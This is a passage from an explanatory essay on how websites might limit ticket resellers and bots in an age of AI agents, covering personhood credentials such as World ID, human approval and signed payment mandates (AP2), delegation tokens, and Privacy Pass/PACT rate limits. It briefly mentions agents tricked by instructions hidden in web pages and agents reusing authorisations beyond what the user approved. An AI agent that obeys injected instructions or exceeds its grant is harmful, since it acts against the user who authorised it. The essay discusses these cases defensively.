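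These goals take the form of ideal functionalities, a standard tool in cryptography. An ideal functionality is an imaginary, perfectly honest party that does the whole job, and a security proof shows that an attacker can achieve no more against the real protocol than against this party. Such a proof can rule out forged credentials and protocols that leak information, but it can't show that the issuer's records are correct or who is directing the person holding the phone.

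The counting goal can also be an inequality. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a system based on the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer by the end of 2026. A person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds a state identity, and the issuer signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them. The person's browser spends one token to open a session at a website. If the site accepts a set I of issuers, and issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens per period, then the number N of separate visitors that one person can appear as satisfies

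N ≤ Σ kᵢ, summed over the issuers i in I.

A person may let a program use their tokens, and the site can't tell when they do. The design deliberately allows this because the program's use counts against its owner's allowance. If each person gets N tokens per period, and each token allows one session of T minutes at up to R pages a minute, a person and their programs together can fetch at most N × R × T pages per period.

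The bound holds only if every issuer is honest and each person has a single pseudonym at each issuer. The current wallet design doesn't meet the second condition because it lets users delete a pseudonym and create another. As Porcelli acknowledges, a person can therefore get a further allowance by presenting their identity again. The mathematics is correct, but for now it counts pseudonyms rather than people, which a Sybil attacker could exploit.

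### Theft and transfer

Adler and colleagues concede that attackers may steal or buy credentials, and that transfer is hard to prevent. They also expect people to verify an account and hand it to an AI if a service doesn't limit how often they can do so. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the guarantees of systems like World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials.

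Proponents argue that a cap of one credential per person still limits the damage. Someone who lets an AI deceive people through their one verified dating profile is less dangerous than someone with hundreds of profiles. A person who posts disinformation from one account can't invent a crowd of supporters to make it look popular. The cap also makes credentials expensive to buy, because there are few of them and each seller gives up their only one.

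This argument is convincing for harms that require many accounts, such as rigged polls and fake reviews. Counting unique people does little to stop a fraud that needs one account and one victim. The argument about price is also stronger for selling a credential than for lending it once. Somebody who has no interest in a concert loses nothing by letting a reseller use their ticket allowance, and because each concert has a separate nullifier, they can still buy tickets to the next one.

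### World ID in late 2026

World ID is by far the largest system of this kind. Adler and colleagues report 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, compared with about 17,000 members for Proof of Humanity in 2022 and several thousand for Idena. By April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*, the company counted 18 million people with verified irises, who had used their credentials 150 million times. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, with an average of about eight uses each. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that people must still visit an Orb to prove they are human.

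The most prominent new use is on video calls. World ID for Zoom became generally available to business customers on October 18, 2026. The service compares the face image from the Orb, a live selfie and frames from the call (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). If all three match, other participants see a "Human" badge. World offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the firms adopting the technology.

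This is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Bain Capital's crypto arm and Pantera Capital, another early partner, had both bought World's cryptocurrency, and Torpey cites a report that no bank had signed up by name. More importantly, the Zoom product mainly matches faces. On a call with six colleagues, the danger is that one of them is a deepfake, and it hardly matters whether any of them has a second account. The badge also lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days, so a call can take place long after the check.

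### Who gets left out

A person who fails a CAPTCHA can try again, but someone without a credential may lose access to every service that requires one. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identification, and that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and people might dismiss anything an unverified person writes. Biometrics reach more people than documents do, but Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* points out that eye disorders may reduce the accuracy of iris recognition.

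One reply is to accept credentials from several issuers, so that someone without a passport can use an iris scan or a web of trust. But each additional issuer gives the reseller another credential per person. Adler and colleagues suggest choosing issuers that serve different populations, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. That works for states, but a global iris system overlaps with all of them. They also recommend requiring credentials only for extra features. People without credentials can then still use the basic service, but the requirement doesn't protect that service.

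### Privacy

One objection to iris scanning, noted in National Defense University's *The Orb's Eye*, is that people can't replace an iris pattern as they would a password. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) adds that even if World keeps no photographs, it still stores codes derived from them, which thieves could steal. The cryptographer Matthew Green raised a similar worry about a large collection of iris codes, even without names attached.

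World responded by splitting up the codes. TACEO's *MPC for iris code uniqueness*, from a company that worked on the system, describes how several parties can check whether a code is already present without any of them seeing it. The simplest way to split a secret shows why this is possible. To hide the number 11, one can give three parties 47, 30 and 34, which add up to 111, and agree to keep only the last two digits of the sum. Any two shares reveal nothing about the secret, because the third could be any number. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes*, World then deleted its earlier iris code system. The Orb's images go to the user's phone.

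This protects well against a thief who breaks into one database. It doesn't help if enough of the parties collude, or if the Orb itself is compromised. Adler and colleagues note that confirming such hardware has no hidden access is difficult, and that publishing the designs only partly solves this problem.

Regulators have objected to things that cryptography can't fix, and Torpey lists several of their decisions. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning because its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data in 2025 because it had obtained people's consent by offering them cryptocurrency, and the Philippine regulator issued an order on similar grounds later that year. The company's product chief replies that users don't have to hand over their photos and that the code is open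 to inspection, but someone who needs the money may still not have agreed freely.

A system without biometrics avoids these problems, but still gives the issuer power. In Porcelli's design, a state that also acts as issuer would know who collects tokens and how often, though not which websites they visit. It could also revoke someone's identity, which would stop them from getting new tokens at the next renewal.

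Unlinkability also covers only the credential. Alice's nullifiers at the ticket seller and the forum don't match, but her IP address and browser settings may match. Porcelli proposes hiding the address with the Tor network. Tor users also face CAPTCHAs most often, so they might benefit more than most people from a token that proves they are human.

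## The case for requiring a person's approval

A ticket seller can count people to learn how many customers it has, but not whether any of them wanted the tickets their accounts bought. A person who lends an account to the reseller counts as one customer, and so does a fan whose assistant misread the date and bought seats for the wrong night. Some people therefore want to check the action. Under their proposal, an accountable person must approve the purchase, but either a person or a program can then click the button.

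Requiring a person's approval treats innocent hybrids better than a CAPTCHA does. The blind customer with an assistant and the fan who is asleep when sales open can both show that they approved what their software is doing. The approval also gives the seller someone to hold responsible if the purchase is fraudulent.

A person can approve an act just before it happens or grant authority in advance. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards, describes payments as moving from the first to the second. Traditionally a human approves each transaction, while an agent can decide "if, when, and how to transact" from earlier instructions. Approving each act gives better evidence of what the person wants. Granting authority in advance saves the person the time this takes, but someone must first work out what the agent may do.

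### Approval at the moment of action

A system has a human in the loop if a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The best-known law on the subject is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and halt the system, for example with a stop button. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs.

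Article 14 generally requires only that a person be able to step in, not that someone approve each decision, as the phrase "human in the loop" might suggest. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive the second reviewer for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which is presumably where many of these matches happen.

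None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites late technical standards among its reasons, postponed the start to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a screening system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying.

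AI agents often use a simpler arrangement, the permission prompt. Before the agent deletes a file or sends a payment, its software pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse the action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, note that this way users don't have to foresee every case. A written policy can allow some actions, forbid others, and leave the rest to a prompt. But people who see too many prompts develop "prompt fatigue" and grant permission without looking properly. Showing fewer prompts is also risky, because software decides which actions need one, and if it misjudges an important action, the user isn't asked. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and prompts for rare or sensitive ones.

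Approval is only worth having if the reviewer could have said no for a good reason. That takes four things:

- **Information.** The reviewer has to see what will actually happen. "Allow the agent to continue?" is not enough, while "Pay $180 for two seats on June 4" probably is.
- **Competence.** The European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers organisations that use high-risk systems, requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.
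- **Time.** Neither article mentions it, unless it counts as part of the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. A reviewer with 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without breaks.
- **Power to refuse.** Article 26 requires overseers to have authority. But an employee whose manager counts closed cases may have that authority on paper and still avoid using it.

The relying party can seldom check any of these, because it receives only a click. Organisations must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. These might show that somebody approved a case every four seconds, but only after the fact. Whether reviewers who have everything on the list catch a machine's errors is a separate empirical question.

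### Binding an approval to one act

A person's approval is of little use if somebody can attach it to a different act. EU payment rules address this with a requirement called dynamic linking. The customer has to see the amount and the payee, and the approval code is valid only for that amount and payee.

One way to build this is to give the bank and the customer's phone a shared secret key k. When Alice approves a payment of €180 to the ticket seller, her phone computes

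c = H(k, amount, payee, n),

where H is a hash function and n is a number that the bank uses only once. The bank does the same calculation with the payment order it received and compares the results. If a thief intercepts c and sends it with an order for €1,800, or with a different payee, the bank gets a different value and refuses. Sending the original order again fails too, because the bank has already used n.

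Tying each answer to a specific amount and payee would also have stopped the mafia fraud, in which a gang relays Alice's answers from a restaurant to a jeweller to buy a diamond. If her answers were valid only for €40 to the restaurant, her bank would refuse to pay the jeweller. The gang could still relay her messages, but could only use them to pay her restaurant bill. Unlike distance bounding, this works even if a person takes several seconds to respond.

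This works only if Alice sees the same order that her code covers. If the restaurant owner controls the screen, he can show her the price of the meal while her card approves the diamond. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in ordinary business. Two managers may approve a batch of payments on a screen that doesn't match the file their company later sends, or a supplier's account number may change after somebody has approved the invoice. The paper comes from ChainIT, which has a payment system to promote, but these problems don't depend on its product.

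ChainIT proposes hashing the whole transaction, including the payer, destination, currency, fees and period of validity, and having the person approve exactly those details. Each approved transaction then gets a credential that works once. The system sets aside the money before issuing the credential. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass a check against the same remaining balance when the limit had room for only one.

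Binding each approval to one payment closes the time gap between check and act. If a person opened an account in March, a program can't use that check to pay in June, because the June payment needs its own code. Binding also narrows the scale gap. One approval no longer covers 500 purchases, but one person can still give 500 approvals in about 42 minutes, at five seconds each. The control gap stays open, because the code shows that someone with Alice's phone agreed to the payment but not whose idea it was.

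### Authority granted in advance

Most fans would rather not be there to approve a purchase when tickets go on sale at three in the morning. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

They give an example of what can go wrong without it. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that don't list its limitations. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can, and opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. The login was valid but didn't identify what was reading the records. If the agent had its own credential, it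 could have specified that it handles only text, and the portal could have requested that a human watch the video.

The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another, or let a calendar application read their flight bookings. The user first logs in to an identity provider such as Google and registers the agent there, which the agent's vendor could do automatically. The user then issues a permission. The service receives three tokens, which are signed pieces of data:

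- The user's ID token comes from the identity provider and says who the user is, just as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can do, its limitations, and its relationship to other systems.
- The delegation token carries the user's own signature. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their hashes, and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires or how to revoke it. It can also summarise the agent's goal and give an address where the service can log what the agent does.

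To verify the grant, the ticket seller checks that the first two tokens are genuine, that the delegation token refers to exactly those two, and that the user signed it. It then checks that the permission is still in force and covers the request. If Alice's token allows two seats and her agent asks for four, the seller refuses. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Alice's permission to a different agent.

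The hard part is writing down what the agent may do, because an instruction like "Get me good seats" is difficult to enforce. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources such as files, accounts and tools, and they rely mainly on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's directories but not to the financial folders. A language model turns this into formal rules, which the user reviews. Even if somebody later tricks the agent with instructions hidden in a web page, the file system still won't open the financial folders.

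They acknowledge that the user may miss a subtle mistake in the translation, and that this is more likely with longer rules. So a grant in advance also depends on careful human review. The review happens only once, but a missed mistake affects everything the agent does under the grant.

There is also a legal argument for delegation tokens. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an agent's actions if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission, even if the principal never gave it. South and colleagues note uncertainty about how such doctrines will adapt to AI agents. They cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the company responsible. With a signed grant, the seller doesn't have to infer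 from appearances whether the agent has permission, and Alice is protected if her agent does something she never allowed.

The design puts Alice's privacy at risk because the identity provider takes part in every login and can see which services her agents visit. It could then build a profile of her, which the nullifiers in personhood systems are meant to prevent. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, though this adds complexity.

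The agent-ID token also describes the agent that somebody registered, which may not be the one now running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who registers one model and later swaps in another. It proposes comparing the agent's behaviour over time with that of the registered model. That might catch a crude substitute, but a service that handles only one purchase from an agent has little behaviour to compare.

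### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced a new version that lets agents pay while the user is away, for example to buy limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

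Each purchase needs two signed authorisations, called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the same merchant-signed checkout document, so nobody can use the approval for one basket to pay for another. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, from a companion standard for online shopping, adds that the signature on the checkout mandate covers the merchant's signature. The merchant therefore can't raise the price afterwards without invalidating the mandate.

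If the user is present, the agent fills the basket, and a "trusted surface" displays it and asks for approval, for example with a fingerprint. AP2 requires this surface to run on deterministic code, without a language model, because it treats every agent as a potential attacker. This is a good answer to the problem of the restaurant owner's screen, because the agent can propose anything but doesn't control the display on which the user reads the proposal. However, the agent's maker may supply the surface within the same app, so the user still has to trust that company.

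AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also covers a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000 in total. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and writes this up as "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished basket. They can limit the merchants, items, price and dates.
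2. The user approves them on the trusted surface and leaves. The mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and sends them together with the open ones.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the conditions. A merchant that isn't sure what the user wanted can insist that the user come back and confirm.

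In a sample in the documentation, the user authorises the purchase of one pair of limited-edition sneakers for up to $200. The authorisation lasts an hour, and the agent signs for a $199 pair 19 seconds into that hour.

There is a time gap here too, but the user can choose its length. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. For the sneakers that might be an hour, but for a concert that goes on sale in three weeks it is at least three weeks, and the user may have made other plans by then. The conditions also protect only the preferences they include. AP2 defines no condition for "close to the main stage", so somebody has to turn that wish into a list of acceptable ticket types. If the list is just "standing or seated", two seats behind a pillar for $990 meet every condition.

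Two other details weaken the evidence. AP2 forbids an agent to present further open mandates until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, since it could otherwise buy several baskets with one authorisation. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so payment companies would be wise to track how often each authorisation is used as well. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key in place of the user's, as in the sneaker sample. The merchant then relies on the provider's statement that the user agreed. That may be enough for a shoe sale, but it is poor evidence if the user and the provider later disagree about what the user approved.

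### Signed requests and registered agents

Two other systems identify who or what is behind an agent but don't record approval of any particular act. With Web Bot Auth, a platform cryptographically signs the web requests it sends, so a website can verify that a request came from that platform without relying on its IP address or the name the software gives for itself. Cloudflare names OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service among the companies that sign their requests this way.

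The signature helps the ticket seller tell a well-known company's agent from an impostor. It doesn't show which customer sent the agent or whether that customer wants the tickets. If the reseller runs 500 agents on one platform, all 500 have valid signatures. Cloudflare recommends this kind of identification for crawlers and other large operators that don't mind being recognisable, but argues that ordinary users should be able to stay anonymous.

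*Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes World's AgentKit, which lets someone with a World ID register one or many agents under it. Each agent can then prove to a compatible website that a real, unique person is behind it, without revealing who. World launched the toolkit in March 2026 and pointed to Moltbook, the social network for agents, as evidence that it was needed. Within days of Moltbook's launch, 1.6 million agents had registered, and nobody could reliably say how many people were behind them.

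AgentKit could let the ticket seller apply its limit of four tickets to each person, however many agents that person runs. It is less suited to recording approval. The proof shows that someone registered the agent, perhaps months earlier, but nothing in Snow's account suggests that it covers what the agent is buying today. The website also can't bill the person, because it doesn't learn who they are. AgentKit might even make puppeteering easier, because a person who lends the reseller a World ID could register the reseller's agents once and then do nothing more unless World checks again.

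South and colleagues suggest combining personhood credentials with delegation, so that a site could require both proof of a unique person and a signed grant. That would provide much of what AgentKit lacks, but the seller still wouldn't know why the person signed.

### Understanding and freedom to refuse

If the screen shows the terms accurately and the cryptography is sound, a relying party can know that a person approved those exact terms, but not that the person understood them. AP2 defines the trusted surface as an interface that is "trusted to get informed user consent", so the merchant has to assume that the consent was informed. A user may press the button without reading, or may ask a model whether to approve and do whatever it recommends. In the second case the user resembles an echoborg, a person who speaks a chatbot's words, except that the user supplies a fingerprint instead of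 a voice.

The signature also doesn't show that the person was free to refuse. A fraudster might phone a bank customer and convince her that she must move her savings to a safe account. She reads the correct amount and account name on her screen and approves the transfer. Dynamic linking works as intended, but the fraudster still receives the money. Similarly, an employee who will lose his job if he refuses to sign produces the same valid signature as one who has thought the matter over.

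One reply is that ink signatures never proved that the signer understood the document or signed freely either, yet businesses still rely on them. The law can deal with mistakes and pressure afterwards, and a signed record makes that easier. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. The Act can release a person from an error made while dealing with an automated system that offered no reasonable way to correct it.

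This position is reasonable when the parties can undo the act and the person who signed can pay for the damage. A seller can cancel concert tickets, and a bank can sometimes recover a transfer. It is much less reassuring when the damage is permanent, or when an adversary has chosen who signs. The reseller can pay 500 strangers to approve four tickets each, on screens that accurately describe the purchase and with a new code for every purchase. All of them understand what they are buying and could refuse. If the seller later takes action against them, it will find 500 people who each earned a few dollars, and the reseller's name won't appear on any of the mandates.

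## The case for limiting any visitor, human or machine

Puzzles and approvals don't separate a fan from a reseller, because either can find a person to solve the puzzle or give the approval. The clearest difference between them is how many tickets they buy. The ticket seller could therefore limit how much a visitor of any kind can do.

Cloudflare argued for this approach in April 2026, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, followed in June. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* observes that bots do harm because they operate at scale. Spammers post comments on huge numbers of pages, and thieves try long lists of stolen passwords, neither of which would be feasible by hand. To stop this, a site only needs to know whether a visitor is within a limit, not who they are or what software they run. Cloudflare reasons that a server that can handle 100 requests a second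 but receives 200 has to drop half of them, whoever sent them.

Sites have long set rate limits by IP address, but these can block ordinary visitors without stopping attackers. Customers of a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through its own servers, share addresses, so a limit that suits one household shuts many of them out. An attacker who rents thousands of home IP addresses gets a separate allowance for each. A limit works only if it applies to something an attacker can't cheaply get more of. Mozilla suggests phone numbers, paid subscriptions and accounts in good standing in a longer technical post. A personhood credential would also work. But a site that asks for a phone number can identify the visitor.

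### Cloudflare's trilemma

Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which access to the web can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked visitor can return under a new name. Logging in with an account from another company makes visitors accountable, but they have to register, and that company learns which sites they use. Combining anonymity with accountability probably requires a body that sets and enforces rules. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that offers both to the same party. The closest precedent is the certificate system that websites use to prove their identity, but it holds websites accountable rather than visitors.

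Cloudflare also insists that the open web must stay decentralised, which by its own account means giving up either anonymity or accountability. It hopes to keep all three but admits that it doesn't fully know how. Its position is consistent, because this trilemma describes existing systems and nobody has proved that it holds for all possible ones. Accountability also comes in degrees. For example, a block still has some effect if the blocked visitor can return anonymously but has to pay $50 each time.

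### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass, a protocol that has existed since 2018, provides part of the solution. It originally spared Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. A visitor proves something once to an issuer, for example by solving a CAPTCHA, and receives tokens to use at websites later. A website can check that a token is genuine, but the token doesn't reveal who received it, even if the website and the issuer pool their records.

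One way to achieve this is a blind signature. In an example with small numbers, the issuer publishes 55 and 3. A valid signature on a token is a number whose cube, divided by 55, leaves the token as the remainder. Anyone can check a signature, but making one requires a secret exponent, here 27, which the issuer can work out because it knows that 55 = 5 × 11.

Alice's browser chooses the token 7 and a random blinding number, 3. It multiplies 7 by 3³ to get 189, divides by 55, and sends the issuer the remainder, 24. The issuer raises 24 to the 27th power, divides by 55 again, and returns the remainder, 29. The browser removes the blinding by finding the number that leaves a remainder of 29 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 55. This is 28, since 3 × 28 = 84 = 55 + 29. 28 is a valid signature on 7 because 28³ = 21,952, which leaves a remainder of 7.

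The issuer has seen 24 and 29, while the website will see 7 and 28. Almost any other token could also have produced 24 with a different blinding number, so the issuer's records don't help to identify Alice. Real versions use far larger numbers. They also hash the token first, because otherwise anyone could pick a signature and cube it to get a matching token.

Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Apple has used a version called Private Access Tokens since 2022 to spare its customers CAPTCHAs. But Privacy Pass has two weaknesses as a general rate limit. If a visitor receives 100 tokens and starts misbehaving after the second, nobody can cancel the other 98 without cancelling everyone's tokens or putting users' privacy at risk. A token also reveals its issuer. If Alice spends a token that her newspaper issues to subscribers, the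 ticket seller learns what she reads, and tokens from several issuers could together identify her.

### Private Access Control Tokens

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would address both weaknesses. Trouton (2025), of Google, put the idea on the agenda of a W3C anti-fraud group that December, and participants at a London workshop worked out a design in May 2026. Schlesinger (2026), also of Google, reports that the first priority was to let effort a user has already made at one site count at others. Techzine's *Cloudflare and browsers launch PACT to against bot abuse* lists Cloudflare, Firefox, Chrome, Edge and Shopify as the partners in the public announcement that June.

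Suppose Alice pays for a VPN and wants concert tickets. PACT would work as follows:

1. The VPN company acts as an Anchor, which vouches that a user has something scarce. It gives Alice's browser an Endorsement, a token that works once.
2. Alice visits the ticket seller, which acts as its own Moderator, the party that sets and enforces the limit. Her browser spends the Endorsement and receives a Credential. The browser proves that the Endorsement came from an Anchor on the seller's list, but not which one.
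3. Whenever Alice buys something, her browser presents the Credential. The seller replaces it with a new one, which can carry more access if she has behaved well or less if she hasn't.

Several sites can share a Moderator, so abuse on one reduces a visitor's access to all of them. A visitor without an Endorsement could still get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or opening an account.

The Credential could be an anonymous credit token with a hidden balance. If Alice starts with four credits, she spends one on her first ticket and gets back a Credential with three. The seller learns that she had enough credit, but not how much, and can't connect the purchase to her next one. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) points out that the browser can't spend again until the replacement arrives, so each initial Credential supports only one session at a time. The seller can also cut Alice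 off by not sending a replacement, which solves the problem of leftover tokens.

The hidden balance is a privacy risk. A dishonest Moderator could give every visitor a different starting balance, then recognise each one by deducting one credit at a time until the proof fails. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, therefore want browsers to limit how many times they present Credentials in one context.

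### The weakest Anchor

Hiding the Anchor protects Alice, but it makes the seller's job harder. Suppose the seller accepts Endorsements from a VPN company that charges $5 a month and from an email provider whose accounts are free. The seller would like to trust the VPN's customers more, but it can't tell which visitors they are. If it gave them a larger allowance, the size of the allowance would reveal the Anchor. Everyone therefore has to start with the same access, and Mozilla concludes that the seller should set it at a level that is safe for the weakest Anchor it accepts.

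The seller can raise a visitor's access once it has seen how they behave. This helps a site that people visit every day, but it helps much less with a concert that sells out in ten minutes, because many fans will be using a new Credential.

### AI agents

An AI agent can carry its owner's Credential. It then gets as much access as its owner would, and if it floods the site with requests, the owner loses that access. The Credential doesn't show which of them is using it. The company that runs the agent could instead act as an Anchor for its own agents, and sites could decide whether to accept its Endorsements. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes rate limits for web bots that, unlike Web Bot Auth, do not tie a request to a specific sender, and describes how to build them from Anchors and Moderators.

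Innocent hybrids therefore need no exception. But as with World's AgentKit, the seller doesn't learn the owner's name and can't send a bill, so the only penalty is losing access.

### Progress since June

On July 6, 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published two drafts through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The architecture draft sets out MoLE's roles and requirements. The companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), offers two ways to handle Endorsements and three for Credentials, including anonymous credit tokens. It describes the protocols as "not final", and part of the cryptography depends on another document that was still incomplete.

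Both were individual drafts that no IETF working group had adopted, though the IETF did create a mailing list to discuss the design. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, reported on July 31 that sites could not yet use PACT. Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass* documentation likewise describes production uses of the older technology for rate limiting as still in development. The case for PACT therefore rests on its design, because there is no record of how it performs against real attackers.

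### What abuse would cost

If an attacker wants to perform N acts, each credential allows r of them, and a credential costs c, the credentials cost

(N / r) × c,

with N / r rounded up to a whole number. Suppose the ticket seller allows four tickets per credential and the reseller can buy credentials for $2 each, an invented price. The reseller needs 500 credentials for 2,000 tickets and pays $1,000.

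The 500 credentials would cost $1,000 whether one program used them all, one person did, or 500 people used one each, though wages and computing costs would vary. Better AI wouldn't reduce the $1,000 unless it made credentials cheaper to obtain, for example by opening and maintaining free accounts automatically.

However, $1,000 is only 50 cents a ticket. If the reseller makes $20 on each ticket before this expense, it still keeps $39,000. The limit makes an attack unprofitable only if the credential's cost per act, c / r, is greater than the value of one act, so here a credential would have to cost more than $80. The limit works better against comment spam. If a $2 credential allows 100 comments, each comment costs two cents, and a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from each would lose money.

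The best argument for the design is probably that, unlike a CAPTCHA, it burdens the attacker more than the honest user even for a single credential. Under PACT, Alice uses a subscription she already has, while the reseller has to buy 500 credentials that it has no other use for.

The choice of Anchors affects both r and c. Schlesinger and colleagues note that a malicious user who holds E Endorsements and can make X requests before losing a credential can make X × E requests in total. Accepting several Anchors therefore loosens the limit, just as accepting several issuers of personhood credentials does. Since all Endorsements give the same starting access, the reseller will buy the cheapest kind.

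Adjusting access based on behaviour helps against spam, because a Moderator can cut off a spammer before they use up their allowance. It does little against the reseller, because a credential used to buy four tickets and then not used again looks just like a fan's.

### Token farming

rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the proposal. One of its objections is that people will farm tokens. If a token issued in one place is valuable in another, brokers will collect tokens from willing users or infected computers and sell them. The struggle would then be over whether an Anchor had good reason to issue a token, which fewer parties are in a position to judge.

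The designers expect some of this. Anchors are supposed to ration Endorsements, Moderators can stop accepting a careless Anchor, and the credit tokens prevent a buyer from using one credential in many sessions at once. In the formula, farming determines c but doesn't defeat the limit. This reply is fair as long as c stays reasonably high. If farmed credentials cost two cents instead of $2, the reseller would pay $10 for all 500.

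The reply also requires Moderators to identify careless Anchors, which is difficult when the system hides the Anchor. Mozilla proposes that browsers submit the Anchor's name in encrypted form, so that several parties can jointly compute how much abuse came through each Anchor without identifying anybody's Anchor. In the July architecture draft, the section on this feedback was still a placeholder. Without the feedback, a Moderator would notice the abuse but not know which Anchor to drop. A stolen signing key would be even worse, because the thief could create unlimited Endorsements and c would fall to almost zero.

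rud.is expects farming to push the system towards approved hardware, since an issuer that limits tokens per user needs something stable to count, and a chip in the device is the obvious candidate. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have had devices vouch for their browser and operating system in this way. Mozilla opposes hardware checks and replies that accounts and subscriptions are scarce too. This is convincing for subscriptions. Free accounts are easier to farm, and a site that had suffered repeated attacks might well prefer the chip.

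### New gatekeepers

The other main objection is that tokens would become practically compulsory without anyone having decided that they should be. They would begin as a way to spare people CAPTCHAs, but as more visitors had them, sites would have reason to grow more suspicious of those who didn't. rud.is calls this a ratchet, and expects it to hurt Tor users, people with old devices, archives such as the Internet Archive, and researchers who scan the internet for security problems.

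It also disputes how urgent the problem is, citing an analysis by Davi Ottenheimer. Cloudflare's figure that bots make more than half of web requests covers only requests for HTML pages. In Cloudflare's data for all traffic, people account for about two-thirds.

The designers answer that any site can become an Anchor, each Moderator chooses which Anchors to trust, and each site chooses its Moderator. *MoLE Protocols* also asks browsers to randomly leave some challenges unanswered when a site doesn't require a credential, so that sites stay used to visitors without one. This is a clever measure against the ratchet because it makes a missing token weaker evidence of abuse, but it has no effect once a site requires credentials.

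Cloudflare concedes that a system that lets visitors prove things about themselves can become one that requires them to. Its proposed test is that anyone should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. If approval from particular manufacturers became the only workable signal, it says, "we should stop". The test is a good one, but nothing obliges Cloudflare or its partners to apply it. Schlesinger and colleagues also acknowledge that large Moderators have an advantage, because they see more of each visitor's behaviour and a limit shared across more sites leaves less room for abuse. Cloudflare already filters traffic for many sites, so it would be well placed to become a large Moderator.

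The two objections are hard to answer together. If people without an Endorsement can solve a CAPTCHA instead, the web stays open to them. But the reseller can do the same, so c can't be much higher than the cost of getting a CAPTCHA solved. The seller can fix this by giving those visitors a smaller allowance, since it knows they didn't use an Endorsement. That would treat people worse for not having a token, which is the fear expressed on rud.is.

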